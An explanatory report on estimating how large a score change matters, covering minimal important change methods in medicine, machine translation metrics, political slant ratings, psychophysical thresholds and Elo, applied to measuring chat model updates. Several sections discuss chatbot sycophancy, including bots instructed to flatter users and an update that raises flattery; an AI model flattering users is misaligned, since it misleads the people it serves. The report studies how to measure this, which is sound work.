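The highest of these figures is nearly twice the lowest, even though all of them come from the same patients and answers. Real data show similar gaps. *Estimating minimal important change of the National Institutes of Health Research Task Force impact score* reports a threshold of 2.5 points from the ROC method and 3.4 from predictive modeling, on a measure of how much pain disrupts people's lives. Terwee and colleagues recommend predictive modeling, corrected where necessary, and the simulations support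 that choice. But of the 28 anchor-based studies they reviewed, 24 used some form of the mean change method and only one used predictive modeling.

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by drawing cumulative distribution curves, which show, for every possible gain, the share of a group that gained at least that much. In the invented data, 27% of the patients who felt the same gained 4 points or more, as did 70% of those who felt a little better and 86% of those who felt much better. For 8 points or more, the shares are 6%, 35% and 64%. In a trial, researchers can draw one curve for the treated patients and another for the controls. If a larger share of the treated patients reaches every plausible threshold, the choice of threshold matters much less.

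### What makes an anchor credible

Choosing the right formula doesn't help if the patients' ratings are a poor guide. Devji, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences*, developed a checklist after assembling more than 3,000 published estimates. It has five core questions:

- Did the patient answer both the questionnaire and the anchor, or a proxy if the patient couldn't?
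- Is the anchor easy to understand and relevant to the patient?
- Does it correlate well with the questionnaire?
- Is the estimate precise?
- Does the chosen cut on the anchor mark a small but important difference?

If the anchor were uncorrelated with the change in scores, patients who said "a little better" would have gained as much on average as everyone else, and their average gain couldn't be used to estimate how large a change matters to patients. Devji and colleagues look for a correlation of at least 0.5, whereas Terwee and colleagues accept 0.3. The invented data meet both criteria, but the 5.5-point average is imprecise because only 20 patients said "a little better". Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 7.3.

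There is no agreed answer to the last question on the checklist. *Minimal important change of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score* counted patients as importantly improved only if they said they were "much better" or "completely recovered", because "a little better" may include trivial changes. In the invented data, those who felt much better gained 8.4 points on average, so a stricter cutoff could raise the threshold considerably. Someone who says they are a little better has noticed a change, but many anchors don't record whether that change is important to them.

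### Memory, starting level and direction

To rate a change, patients must remember how they were before, often months earlier. Many judge mainly by how they feel now, which researchers call present-state bias. A patient whose knee feels fine today may report a great improvement even if it was never very bad. Devji and colleagues therefore add four questions for anchors that rely on memory, one about the time between the measurements and three about correlations. If patients are really rating change, their ratings should correlate with the scores both before and after treatment, and most closely with the difference between the two. Pairs of trained raters agreed well on the core questions, but few studies reported enough information to check these correlations, so Devji and colleagues couldn't assess agreement on three of the four extra questions.

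Present-state bias can shift the threshold. Terluin and colleagues' 2026 paper includes data from 411 people who had a knee replaced and rated their pain on a 100-point scale. A method that is robust to this bias gave a threshold of 17 points. Corrected predictive modeling gave one 4 points higher, probably because most patients had improved and many seemed to be judging by their present state. Even 17 points may be more than a minimal change, because almost everyone had improved at least a little and the researchers had to set the cut between "a little" and "much" improved.

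The threshold may also depend on how severe a patient's symptoms are at the start. YHEC's *The minimally important change debate* (2026) describes a study of more than 380,000 British records of hip and knee replacements, in which patients with the worst symptoms needed considerably larger gains before they called the change meaningful. This makes sense, since someone who starts in severe pain may still be unable to climb stairs after a modest gain.

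Some of this dependence may be an artifact, however. Terluin and colleagues split their simulated patients, whose thresholds were unrelated to their starting scores, into a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring half. Predictive modeling gave a threshold of 8.9 points for the lower half and 6.3 for the higher, although the true average was 7.5 in both. Many patients with low first scores scored low partly by chance, so their second scores tend to be higher even if nothing has changed. This inflates their apparent gains and therefore the estimated threshold. Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting patients on a separate measure of their initial health. If the hip and knee study grouped patients by the same scores it used to calculate their gains, some of the difference it found is probably this artifact.

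Improvement and worsening may need separate thresholds too. In one small study of rheumatoid arthritis that Terwee and colleagues cite, patients who felt a little better had improved by an average of 1.1 points on a measure of how much pain interferes with life, while those who felt a little worse had declined by 1.8 points. With 50 or 60 patients in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but researchers with enough data now often estimate the two thresholds separately, as *Score interpretation thresholds for the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer thyroid cancer quality of life questionnaire* does. A developer running a regression test needs the threshold for worsening and can't assume it is the same size as the threshold for improvement.

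### Does a questionnaire have a threshold of its own?

In *Drop the “M”* (2025), Vickers, Nolla and Cella argue that researchers should decide what counts as a minimal change case by case, instead of treating an MID as a fixed property of the questionnaire, as they often do. A general question about feeling better or worse, they argue, may fail to capture the changes that patients actually experience. They also see no good reason to judge one patient's change by the spread of scores in an earlier sample, as distribution-based methods do. The benefit people should demand also depends on the treatment, since a painful, expensive operation has to achieve more than a cheap pill without side effects. Cella also co-wrote Terwee and colleagues' guide to estimating these thresholds, so the criticism comes from within the field.

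A related argument began in early 2026 over scales that weight health states by how much people value them. According to YHEC, Whitehurst and colleagues argue that any improvement on such a scale is important by definition, so a threshold for the smallest important change makes no sense. Johnson and Al Sayah reply that these thresholds remain vital for interpreting scores if researchers use them correctly.

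The point about costs is hard to answer, but it concerns whether a treatment is worth having. How large a change must be before patients regard it as a real improvement is a separate question, and it could have a stable answer even if the first doesn't. Published estimates suggest that in practice it has no single answer either. In *Responder analysis thresholds for complex scales* (2026), IQWiG, the German institute that assesses whether new drugs offer an added benefit, collected estimates from studies that met minimum standards, including following patients over time and using patients' own ratings as the anchor. The thresholds ranged from less than 1% to 38% of the length of the scale. For the total score of one arthritis questionnaire, the WOMAC, 14 estimates ranged from 1.6% to 29.9%.

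Since 2020, IQWiG has applied a flat rule instead of choosing among the published thresholds. When a company reports how many patients responded to a drug, it must count those whose score changed by at least 15% of the scale's range. IQWiG explains that most of the published thresholds were above 10% and mostly below 20%, and describes 15% as a pragmatic choice, not a calculated value. It says explicitly that this is not an MID. The rule is meant to mark a fairly small change that patients can perceive with sufficient certainty, even if some smaller changes are also important. In this report's terms, it is a threshold for noticeable change.

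Critics objected that 15% was vague and too high, and drug companies worried that it would make a benefit harder to prove. IQWiG answered that the companies had offered no data to support this, and that a real effect doesn't generally vanish when the cut-off moves. It also argued that many of the older thresholds came from weak studies. One was the 4-point threshold on a 100-point lung disease questionnaire, which later publications put at 6 to 9 points. That is still far below the 15 points that a 15% threshold would require. On the seven-point questions that Jaeschke and colleagues studied, 15% of the range is 0.9 points, close to what Guyatt called a moderate difference. Only three of the 14 WOMAC estimates lie between 10% and 20%, so the central figure describes that questionnaire poorly.

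The better argument for the rule is that everyone knows it in advance, so a company can't search through 14 published thresholds for the one that makes its drug look best. IQWiG accepts a 15% analysis even if the original trial plan didn't include one. The July 2026 working paper sets out the reasoning and the replies to critics, but doesn't update the 2019 literature search. According to IQWiG, the European cancer research organization EORTC and the Common Sense Oncology initiative also recommend a pragmatic criterion such as 15% where evidence is lacking, with further analyses to check whether the results depend on the criterion chosen.

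In its April 2023 draft guidance on interpreting such scores, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to use several anchors to determine a range of plausible values for a "meaningful score difference", and to fix that range before the main trial. The FDA doesn't accept distribution-based methods on their own. The range should be wider when the anchors disagree or correlate weakly with the score. Companies should also check whether the threshold depends on the starting level or on the direction of change. On this point, the FDA cites Terluin and colleagues' warning against simply splitting patients by their initial scores.

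In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three anchor analyses put the meaningful difference at 3 to 5 points on a 20-point scale. If the whole confidence interval for a drug's average effect lies above 5, most patients would probably consider the effect meaningful. A company that wants to count responders has to commit to a single cut-off and show how the results change under others. The FDA accepts that any cut-off will be wrong for some patients, and wants companies to consider how to balance the risk of missing real benefits against the risk of counting benefits that patients didn't experience.

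The guidance also allows companies to attach meaning to the scores themselves instead of to differences between them. For example, on a mobility scale from 0 to 100, a score of 40 might correspond to much difficulty climbing a flight of stairs and a score of 60 to little difficulty. This makes it fairly easy to judge whether a treatment that moves people from 40 to 60 has helped them. These methods aren't settled. The agenda of the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* workshop (2025) had sessions on both patients' initial severity and score regions. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) still listed the guidance as a draft as of April 2026.

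### From patients to users

A developer could borrow much of this. Vickers and colleagues' point about trade-offs applies almost unchanged, since a slight increase in flattery may be tolerable in an update that prevents dangerous medical errors but not in one that only makes replies faster. The FDA's practice of fixing a range beforehand is also easy to copy. IQWiG's 15% threshold is not easy to copy, because on a flattery test scored from 0% to 100%, a rise from 20% to 34% of replies would fall below it. IQWiG itself excludes scales in natural units, whose results people can interpret directly, and a share of replies is arguably one of those.

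The statistics need more adjustment. Patients who take the same drug have different changes in score, and the ROC method and predictive modeling use that variation to relate the changes to patients' ratings. When a developer updates a model, its disposition score changes only once, so even a thousand users' ratings would all be paired with the same change, and no curve could be fitted. The developer would need ratings of many pairs of versions, or separate scores for the replies that each user received.

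Patients are the best authority on their own fatigue, whereas users are rating a model's behavior and may not know how it has affected them. Someone who enjoys the extra praise might call a more flattering model "much better". Customers who never received a warning from the pharmacy chatbot couldn't report that it was missing. In cases like these, an outcome is a better anchor than an opinion. The stroke study used whether patients went home when they left the hospital.

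For changes that users can judge, the closest medical precedent is a method that Terwee and colleagues describe as an alternative to having patients rate their own change. Patients read short descriptions of two hypothetical people whose scores the researchers already know, and say whether moving from one state to the other would be an important change. Users could compare two sets of replies with known flattery scores in the same way. They wouldn't have to remember the earlier model, and researchers could choose pairs with differences of many sizes. Averaging the differences that users called minimally important would set the threshold too high, as the mean change method does. Terwee and colleagues instead suggest having people rate each difference and applying predictive modeling to the answers.

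## Tying automatic scores to human judgments of AI output

Machine translation researchers have already collected comparisons like these on a large scale. They can calculate an automatic quality score within minutes of changing a translation system, but they need to know how large a gain must be before people would agree that the translations are better. For years nearly everyone used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person. Researchers developed a sense of how much improvement a BLEU point represented, but they couldn't apply it to newer metrics, whose scores have quite different ranges.

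### Score differences in machine translation

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, took 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had rated. For each pair, they recorded the difference in metric score and checked whether the metric favored the same system as the raters. They then sorted the pairs by the size of the difference and calculated the rate of agreement among the 300 pairs closest to each size. The resulting line was jagged, so they fitted a smooth curve to it:

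$$f(x)=\frac{\varphi_1}{1+e^{-\varphi_2 x}}.$$

Here $x$ is the difference in score, $\varphi_1$ is the highest rate of agreement the metric can reach, and $\varphi_2$ determines how quickly agreement approaches that rate. The table gives the score difference needed for each rate of agreement, where guessing would give 50%. CometKiwi is a neural network that scores a translation without comparing it to a human-written one.

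| Agreement with raters | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 0.67 |
| 90% | never | 0.85 |
| 95% | never | 1.18 |

These thresholds imply that $\varphi_1$ is about 0.89 for BLEU, so even an enormous difference in BLEU would agree with human judgments only about 89% of the time. The curve fits the data loosely in places. Among the actual pairs, BLEU needed a difference of about 3.5 points to reach 80% agreement, which is 1.5 times what the fitted curve predicts. Kocmi and colleagues say they chose this type of curve partly because it looked right.

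The averages also combine two kinds of comparison with very different results. When one system was an improved version of the other, a gain of 2 BLEU points matched the raters' ranking about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the systems, the figure was only about 55%, close to chance. Agreement may be higher for successive versions partly because developers mostly test changes they already expect to work. But unrelated systems also make different kinds of mistakes, which are hard to weigh against each other. For chat models, a new system prompt or another round of fine-tuning probably resembles the first case. A newly pretrained model may be closer to the second, even if its name suggests a minor update.

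Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a threshold because it depends on the number of examples tested, as in the invented flattery test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. When Kocmi and colleagues enlarged the test set for three pairs of systems, the difference in CometKiwi score stayed about the same, but the p-value kept falling. They still recommend significance tests, especially for small differences.

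### What agreement with raters leaves out

Kocmi and colleagues present their thresholds as the difference needed for people to notice a change, but they measured agreement about which system is better. Suppose a new system translates 30 sentences in every 1,000 better than the old one, 20 worse and the rest identically. With enough careful raters, the new system would rank higher, and a good metric would also give it a higher score. But a reader comparing the two translations of a random sentence would find them identical 95% of the time. The 70% in the table therefore doesn't mean that 70% of readers noticed a difference.

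Some of the disagreement also comes from the raters. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) explain that human ratings are right on average but vary a lot, while metric scores vary less but are biased. Across 1,324 pairs of older translation systems, BLEU disagreed with the raters on 14% of pairs, mostly because of a bias that more text wouldn't remove. But when two systems are close in quality, or there are few human ratings, a metric can pick the better system more reliably than people can. Successive versions of a chat model will often be that close, so a small panel of users may well be less reliable than the automatic score it is supposed to check.

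The thresholds also matched human judgments less often in later data. BLEU's agreement with raters fell from 74% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 to 61% of those from 2022 and 2023, and CometKiwi's fell from 84% to about 75%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that newer systems may be closer in quality, but the test material and the rating procedure had also changed. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so a chatbot developer can reuse the method but would need to set new thresholds.

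### Combining a few ratings with many scores

More recent work uses human ratings and automatic scores together. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, have people rate both systems' outputs on a small set of inputs, and have a metric score those and many more. The estimated difference in human ratings is

$$\hat{\delta}=\lambda\,\overline{\Delta F}_{U}+\left(\overline{\Delta Y}_{L}-\lambda\,\overline{\Delta F}_{L}\right),$$

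where $\overline{\Delta Y}_{L}$ is the average difference in human ratings on the small set, and $\overline{\Delta F}_{L}$ and $\overline{\Delta F}_{U}$ are the average differences in automatic score on the small set and on the other inputs. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the automatic scores count.

Suppose people rate replies to 100 prompts for flattery and find a new chat model 4 points more flattering than the old version on a 100-point scale. An AI grader finds a difference of 7 points on the same prompts and 5 points on 900 others. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate is $0.5\times5+(4-0.5\times7)=3$ points. This is lower than the human raters' 4 points because the two versions apparently differed more on those 100 prompts than they usually do.

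For any fixed $\lambda$, the result is right on average even if the grader is biased. Automatic scores alone don't correct for this bias. With one AI-based translation metric, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. The number of human ratings saved depends on how closely the automatic and human differences correlate across inputs. With a correlation of 0.6 and plenty of automatic scores, a developer needs about 36% fewer human ratings, because the fraction saved is roughly the square of the correlation.

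Gao and colleagues also recommend giving both systems the same inputs. Using separate inputs raised the variance of purely human comparisons by 16% to 181% across six translation datasets. If people have rated only a few dozen outputs, the standard test can find differences that aren't there. It is safer to use a permutation test, which compares the result with what random relabeling would produce. The method's result is on the human rating scale, so the developer doesn't need a curve to convert BLEU points to that scale, but someone still has to decide how large a difference in ratings matters.

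### Perceived political slant

Some of the largest sets of human judgments of chat models are about political slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 assessments of them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants saw anonymous answers in pairs. They said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and in which direction, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

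OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of -0.17, where negative values lean toward the Democrats, and people saw a left slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored -0.02, and people saw no slant on 21 topics. People's party affiliation affected the size of the slant they saw more than its direction. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

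The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. People, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in the new answers, and Harrison reports that users trusted them more. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. This result is relevant to whether a change matters, because it concerns what people say they would do as well as what they perceive. But people who express interest may not use the models, and the instruction also made the answers more hesitant, so the reduced slant may not fully explain the result.

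Developers could use ratings like these to calibrate an automatic slant score, such as one derived from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which uses open-ended questions. One answer from each of 24 models gives 276 possible pairs per topic, with score differences of many sizes, whereas a single update gives only one difference. A developer could calculate the difference in automatic score for each pair, then fit a curve relating it to the probability that people call one answer more slanted than the other. The curve would show the difference at which, say, 70% of people agree with the automatic score about which answer is more slanted.

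People have to supply the ratings, at least for now. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that AI models' grades for slant often differ from what Americans perceive. As Harrison notes, surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat often, which makes Gao and colleagues' method attractive here. Perceptions can also be a bad target on factual questions, where an accurate answer may seem slanted to many people.

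An anchor between an automatic score and human judgments holds only for the test it was built on. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reruns a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The rerun produced similar results with the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit. The share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. When the rerun also excluded questions on which one of the two positions had little support in its own party, only 15.8% of answers were one-sided. The score moved 64 points with no update to the model, so a 5-point threshold on one version of this test would mean little on another.

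### When partisans disagree

If an update makes answers more agreeable to one side of an issue and less agreeable to the other, the average rating across all raters may not change. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore measure each side's approval separately. They had 7,434 Americans state their positions on contested issues and then rate AI answers to questions, mostly from Reddit, about those issues. People are grouped by their position on each issue, regardless of party. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1 across 20 issues.

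| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, no special instruction | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, no special instruction | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, no special instruction | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Grok's answers please both sides almost equally, but they don't meet this definition because GPT's balanced answers please both sides more.

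For an anchor study, this suggests fitting separate curves for liberals and conservatives and deciding beforehand how to handle changes that raise approval in one group but lower it in the other. Changing GPT's usual answers to balanced ones would raise approval by 8 points in 100 among conservatives and lower it by 3 among liberals. A rule against any loss of more than 2 points in either group would block that change, even though it nearly closes the approval gap between them. But a rule based only on the gap would allow an update that lowered approval equally in both groups.

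On average, each side's approval was only 6 points lower for balanced answers than for answers arguing its own case. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, because many disapproved of including the other side at all. Agreement that an answer "is fair" fell by no more than 2% where approval fell by several times as much, so asking about fairness instead of approval could give a very different threshold for the same automatic score.

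### A scale for perceived sycophancy

A developer could measure flattery with Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). Readers of a conversation rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements. Three concern uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint. Three more concern obsequiousness, including excessive flattery, and two concern excitement about the conversation. The scale has good internal consistency, at 0.83 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1.

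To test the scale, Rehani and colleagues used conversations with chatbots told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. People rated the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. The difference was 1.57 standard deviations in a second sample of readers, who rated other conversations. It was larger when three AI models did the rating, at between 4.5 and 5.1 standard deviations.

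These very large effects show that the scale can distinguish extremes, but they provide little evidence about ordinary updates. If an update moved a model a twentieth of the way from the challenging bot to the flattering one, and ratings rose in proportion, its average rating would rise by 0.07 points. Individual ratings of the same kind of bot vary by about 0.6 points, so a study would need roughly 1,200 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Rehani and colleagues had fewer than 300 readers in each sample, which was ample for their purpose.

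The AI raters couldn't simply replace people either. They gave the flattering bots averages of 4.7 to 4.9, which leaves almost no room to register anything worse. Their scores also showed a difference of about 2 points in excitement, while people's scores showed 0.4. A developer could correct for such errors by collecting human ratings of some of the same conversations.

The parts of the scale need separate attention. Readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited, and the total score can hide opposite shifts in the two. All the readers were judging somebody else's conversation, and people may be slower to spot flattery aimed at themselves. The scale can relate a rise in an automatic flattery score to perceived sycophancy, but none of its statements concern whether the behavior matters, so an anchor for importance needs a further question.

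### A design for two versions of a chat model

Suppose a developer has an old and a new version of a chat model and wants to know how large a rise in the flattery score users would consider important. The developer first fixes the settings, the automatic grader and a set of prompts drawn from ordinary use, then collects many replies to those prompts from both versions.

The developer then assembles these replies into pairs of sets whose shares of flattering replies differ by 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 percentage points. Each set contains answers to the same 20 prompts, half from the old version and half from the new, so readers are less likely to react to a general difference in length or style. Using real replies also avoids the exaggerated behavior of bots built to flatter.

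Participants read two unlabeled sets of replies in random order. They say whether one set is more flattering, then whether the difference would matter to them in an assistant they used every day and, if so, whether it would make the assistant better or worse. Asking these questions separately shows whether people who notice a difference also care about it, and asking whether it is better or worse allows for people who like the flattery. Some participants should supply their own prompts beforehand so that they judge replies addressed to them.

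Even when the two sets are equally flattering, some people will report an important worsening. Imagine that 10% do so, and that the share rises with the difference $x$ as follows:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=-2.20+0.08x.$$

The curve puts the share of people who object at 14% for 5 points of flattery, 20% for 10, 35% for 20 and 55% for 30. If the developer decided in advance that a change is important once it adds 10 percentage points to that share, the threshold is 10 points of flattery. The ROC method and predictive modeling would also give a threshold, but that threshold would depend partly on how many large differences the developer chose to include.

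A study like this needs about 700 comparisons at each size of difference to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 15% from 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing five sizes takes about 3,500 comparisons, or 1,750 people making two each. That is expensive for a routine update, though the studies of political slant were much larger. Participants will also be more alert than ordinary users, who rarely see two versions side by side, so the threshold for noticing a difference in daily use is probably higher.

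Finally, the developer needs to check that the curve applies to the update. Another group compares ordinary replies from the old and new versions, not selected for flattery. If the flattery score rose by 4 points, the curve predicts that about 13% of the group will report an important worsening. If 25% do, the update has probably changed something else users care about that the flattery score doesn't measure.

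## How psychophysics measures the smallest perceptible difference

Since the nineteenth century, psychophysicists have used weights, lights and sounds to study what people notice. *Just-noticeable difference* (Lasky, 2025) defines their basic measure, the just noticeable difference (JND), as the smallest difference people can detect at least half of the time. Companies also use the JND to change products without losing customers. Lasky gives the example of a chocolate maker that faces higher ingredient prices and tests how far it can alter the recipe before people taste the difference.

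In the early nineteenth century, the anatomist Ernst Weber found that the JND grows in proportion to the starting intensity $I$:

$$\Delta I = kI.$$

If someone can just tell 100 grams from 105, the Weber fraction $k$ is 0.05, and they need about 10 extra grams to notice a change from 200. Gustav Fechner later assumed that every just-noticeable difference (JND) feels like an equally large step, which implies that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity.

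Weber's law works well for many senses in the middle of their range but fails near the limits of perception. As the starting intensity approaches zero, the law implies that the smallest noticeable change also approaches zero, but people cannot perceive a stimulus at all until it reaches some minimum strength. *Human sensitivity to vertical self-motion* therefore measures both the faintest movement people can feel from rest and the smallest extra movement they can feel on top of a stronger one.

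### A threshold is a point on a curve

The same person may notice a difference on one trial and miss it on the next. Researchers therefore plot a psychometric function, which gives the share of correct answers at each size of difference. The curve usually rises smoothly, with no single size at which a difference becomes noticeable.

The most common design is a forced choice between two options. In a hearing test of the kind that *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes, the participant listens to two sounds and has to say which one contains the target, such as a higher pitch or a short gap. The target is equally likely to come first or second, so guessing gives 50% correct. *Perception of saccadic reaction time* fits a logistic curve to answers of this kind:

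$$\psi(x)=0.5+\frac{0.5-\lambda}{1+e^{-(x-\alpha)/\beta}}.$$

Here $x$ is the size of the difference, $\alpha$ sets the curve's position and $\beta$ its steepness. The lapse rate $\lambda$ accounts for people pressing the wrong button even when the difference is obvious. Without lapses, the curve reaches the conventional threshold of 75% at $x=\alpha$. This threshold fits Lasky's definition if people notice the difference half of the time and guess otherwise, because half of the guesses will be right.

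Researchers can draw the whole curve with the method of constant stimuli, which presents a fixed set of differences many times each in random order. *Tonal Tinnitus Does Not Interfere with Tone Detection at the Tinnitus Pitch-Matched Frequency* used eight sound levels in runs of 90 trials. Seven levels were near the participant's hearing threshold and came up 10 times each. The other 20 trials used a level too faint to hear, which shows how often people report sounds they can't have heard.

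An adaptive staircase needs fewer trials because it adjusts the difference after each answer. A common rule shrinks the difference after two correct answers in a row and enlarges it after any wrong one. The difference settles where it is equally likely to shrink or grow. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, this happens when $p^2=0.5$, or $p=70.7\%$. *Tests of human auditory temporal resolution* measured this threshold with a staircase. Staircases find a threshold efficiently, but they are worse at measuring the slope of the curve and the rate of false reports, according to the tinnitus paper.

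### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose two users look at pairs of model versions and say whether each pair differs. The first user answers "changed" for 84% of the pairs that really differ and 50% of the identical ones. The second does so for 50% and 16%, respectively. The first user catches more changes only because they are more willing to report one.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. A correct report of a change is a hit, and a report of a change that didn't happen is a false alarm. If $H$ and $F$ are their rates, sensitivity is

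$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For both users, $d'$ is about 1.0. They differ only in bias, the tendency to favor one answer.

Complaints about an update are hard to interpret because announcing a new version may make users more willing to report changes, which raises hits and false alarms together. Calculating $d'$ requires knowing how many people complain when nothing has changed.

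Forced choice removes most of this bias, because observers can't answer "changed" to everything. Each option produces an impression that varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two impressions varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The share of correct choices is then

$$P_{\text{correct}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A score of 75% correct corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.95. If $d'$ grows in proportion to the physical difference, the rest of the curve follows:

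| Size of difference | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a JND | 57% |
| Half a JND | 63% |
| One JND | 75% |
| Two JNDs | 91% |
| Three JNDs | 98% |

When a change is half a JND, people therefore still choose correctly noticeably more often than chance, even if many of them feel they are guessing. If psychophysicists had defined the JND as the change that people identify correctly 90% of the time, every JND on this curve would be almost twice as large.

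### What preferences reveal

Chatbot leaderboards collect a similar kind of judgment when they show people two anonymous replies and ask which is better. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to place items on a scale from such comparisons. If each item produces an impression with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

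This is the forced-choice formula again, with the gap between the items measured in standard deviations. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry later used a logistic curve, which gives very similar results. The Elo scale, which leaderboards borrowed from chess, is a version of their model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}.$$

A 75% preference, which corresponds to one just-noticeable difference (JND), requires a rating gap of $400\log_{10}3$, or about 191 points. A 20-point gap on a leaderboard is about a tenth of a JND, and means that people prefer the higher-rated model 52.9% of the time.

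Preference is still different from discrimination. If half of all users love a more flattering version and the other half hate it, everyone can tell the versions apart, but the preference is 50%, just as it would be if nobody could. A consistent preference shows that people can distinguish two versions, but an even split doesn't show that they can't. A better test of discrimination would present three sets of replies, two of them from the same version, and ask people to pick the odd one out.

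The conversion from Elo also depends on how many replies people read, because replies from the same model vary and this variation is part of $\sigma$. With a 50-point gap, the better model wins 57% of single comparisons. If it lost the other 43% entirely because of which replies people happened to see, a judge who considered ten pairs together before choosing would pick it about 72% of the time, even though the models hadn't changed.

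### Calibrating video quality

Video engineers have made the most systematic use of just noticeable differences (JNDs). Stronger compression saves storage and bandwidth, so a streaming company wants to compress a film as far as it can before viewers notice. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 datasets of human JNDs for images, video and sound, published between 2016 and 2023.

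*VideoSet* (Wang, Katsavounidis and colleagues, 2017) is one of the largest such studies. It used 220 five-second clips at four resolutions, each compressed at up to 51 settings, where a higher setting means stronger compression. About 800 students took part, with at least 30 judging each clip. A student watched the original and a compressed copy one after the other and said whether they could see a difference. The answer determined which setting was tested next. Discarding half of the remaining settings after each answer would have taken six comparisons, but one mistaken answer could ruin the result. Wang and colleagues therefore discarded only a quarter each time, which took eight comparisons.

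For each clip, they then calculated the share of viewers who would see no difference at each setting. The usual threshold in this field is the setting where that share is 75%. This is stricter than a threshold of 75% correct in a forced choice, because if a quarter of viewers see the difference and the rest guess, the group will choose correctly only 62.5% of the time.

The threshold depends heavily on the clip. Viewers began to notice compression at an average setting of 30.5 in a clip of a fast drive through a tunnel, but at 22.6 in a quiet shot of a man at a dinner table. To keep three-quarters of viewers from noticing, an engineer could use a setting of 25 for the tunnel but only 19 for the dinner. At 25, about 70% of viewers would notice the compression in the dinner clip. Fast motion hides flaws in the tunnel clip, and people look closely at faces. Similarly, the same increase in flattery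 might be easier to notice in a short answer than in a long technical one.

Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no question leaves some bias in the results. They excluded students who reported a difference between identical copies, but a student who says "no" when in doubt still gets a higher JND than an equally sensitive student who says "yes".

Testing every film on viewers would be far too expensive, so engineers calibrate an automatic score instead. Netflix developed the best-known one, VMAF, to predict viewers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In *A Framework to Map VMAF with the Probability of Just Noticeable Difference* (2022), Zhu, Ling and colleagues had 24 people rate compressed clips and recorded which pairs of versions got significantly different ratings. The share of such pairs rose with the difference in VMAF, much as agreement with raters rose with the difference in BLEU. They fitted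 separate curves for different starting qualities because the size of a noticeable difference varied along the scale.

The best versions of the method predicted JNDs from five expert viewers with an average error of 3 to 4 VMAF points. Because the method relies on significance tests, a larger panel would also make its "noticeable" step smaller.

Published thresholds for VMAF disagree for similar reasons. Streaming Learning Center's *Finding the Just Noticeable Difference with Netflix VMAF* quotes a contact at Netflix who equated one JND with about 6 points. *Fundamental relationships between subjective quality, user acceptance, and the VMAF metric* (Kah, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) recommends steps of no more than 2 points. In its test with 20 observers and eight videos, the confidence intervals of the ratings always overlapped at differences of 2 points or less, but not always at 3 or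 more. With so few observers, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that nobody sees a difference.

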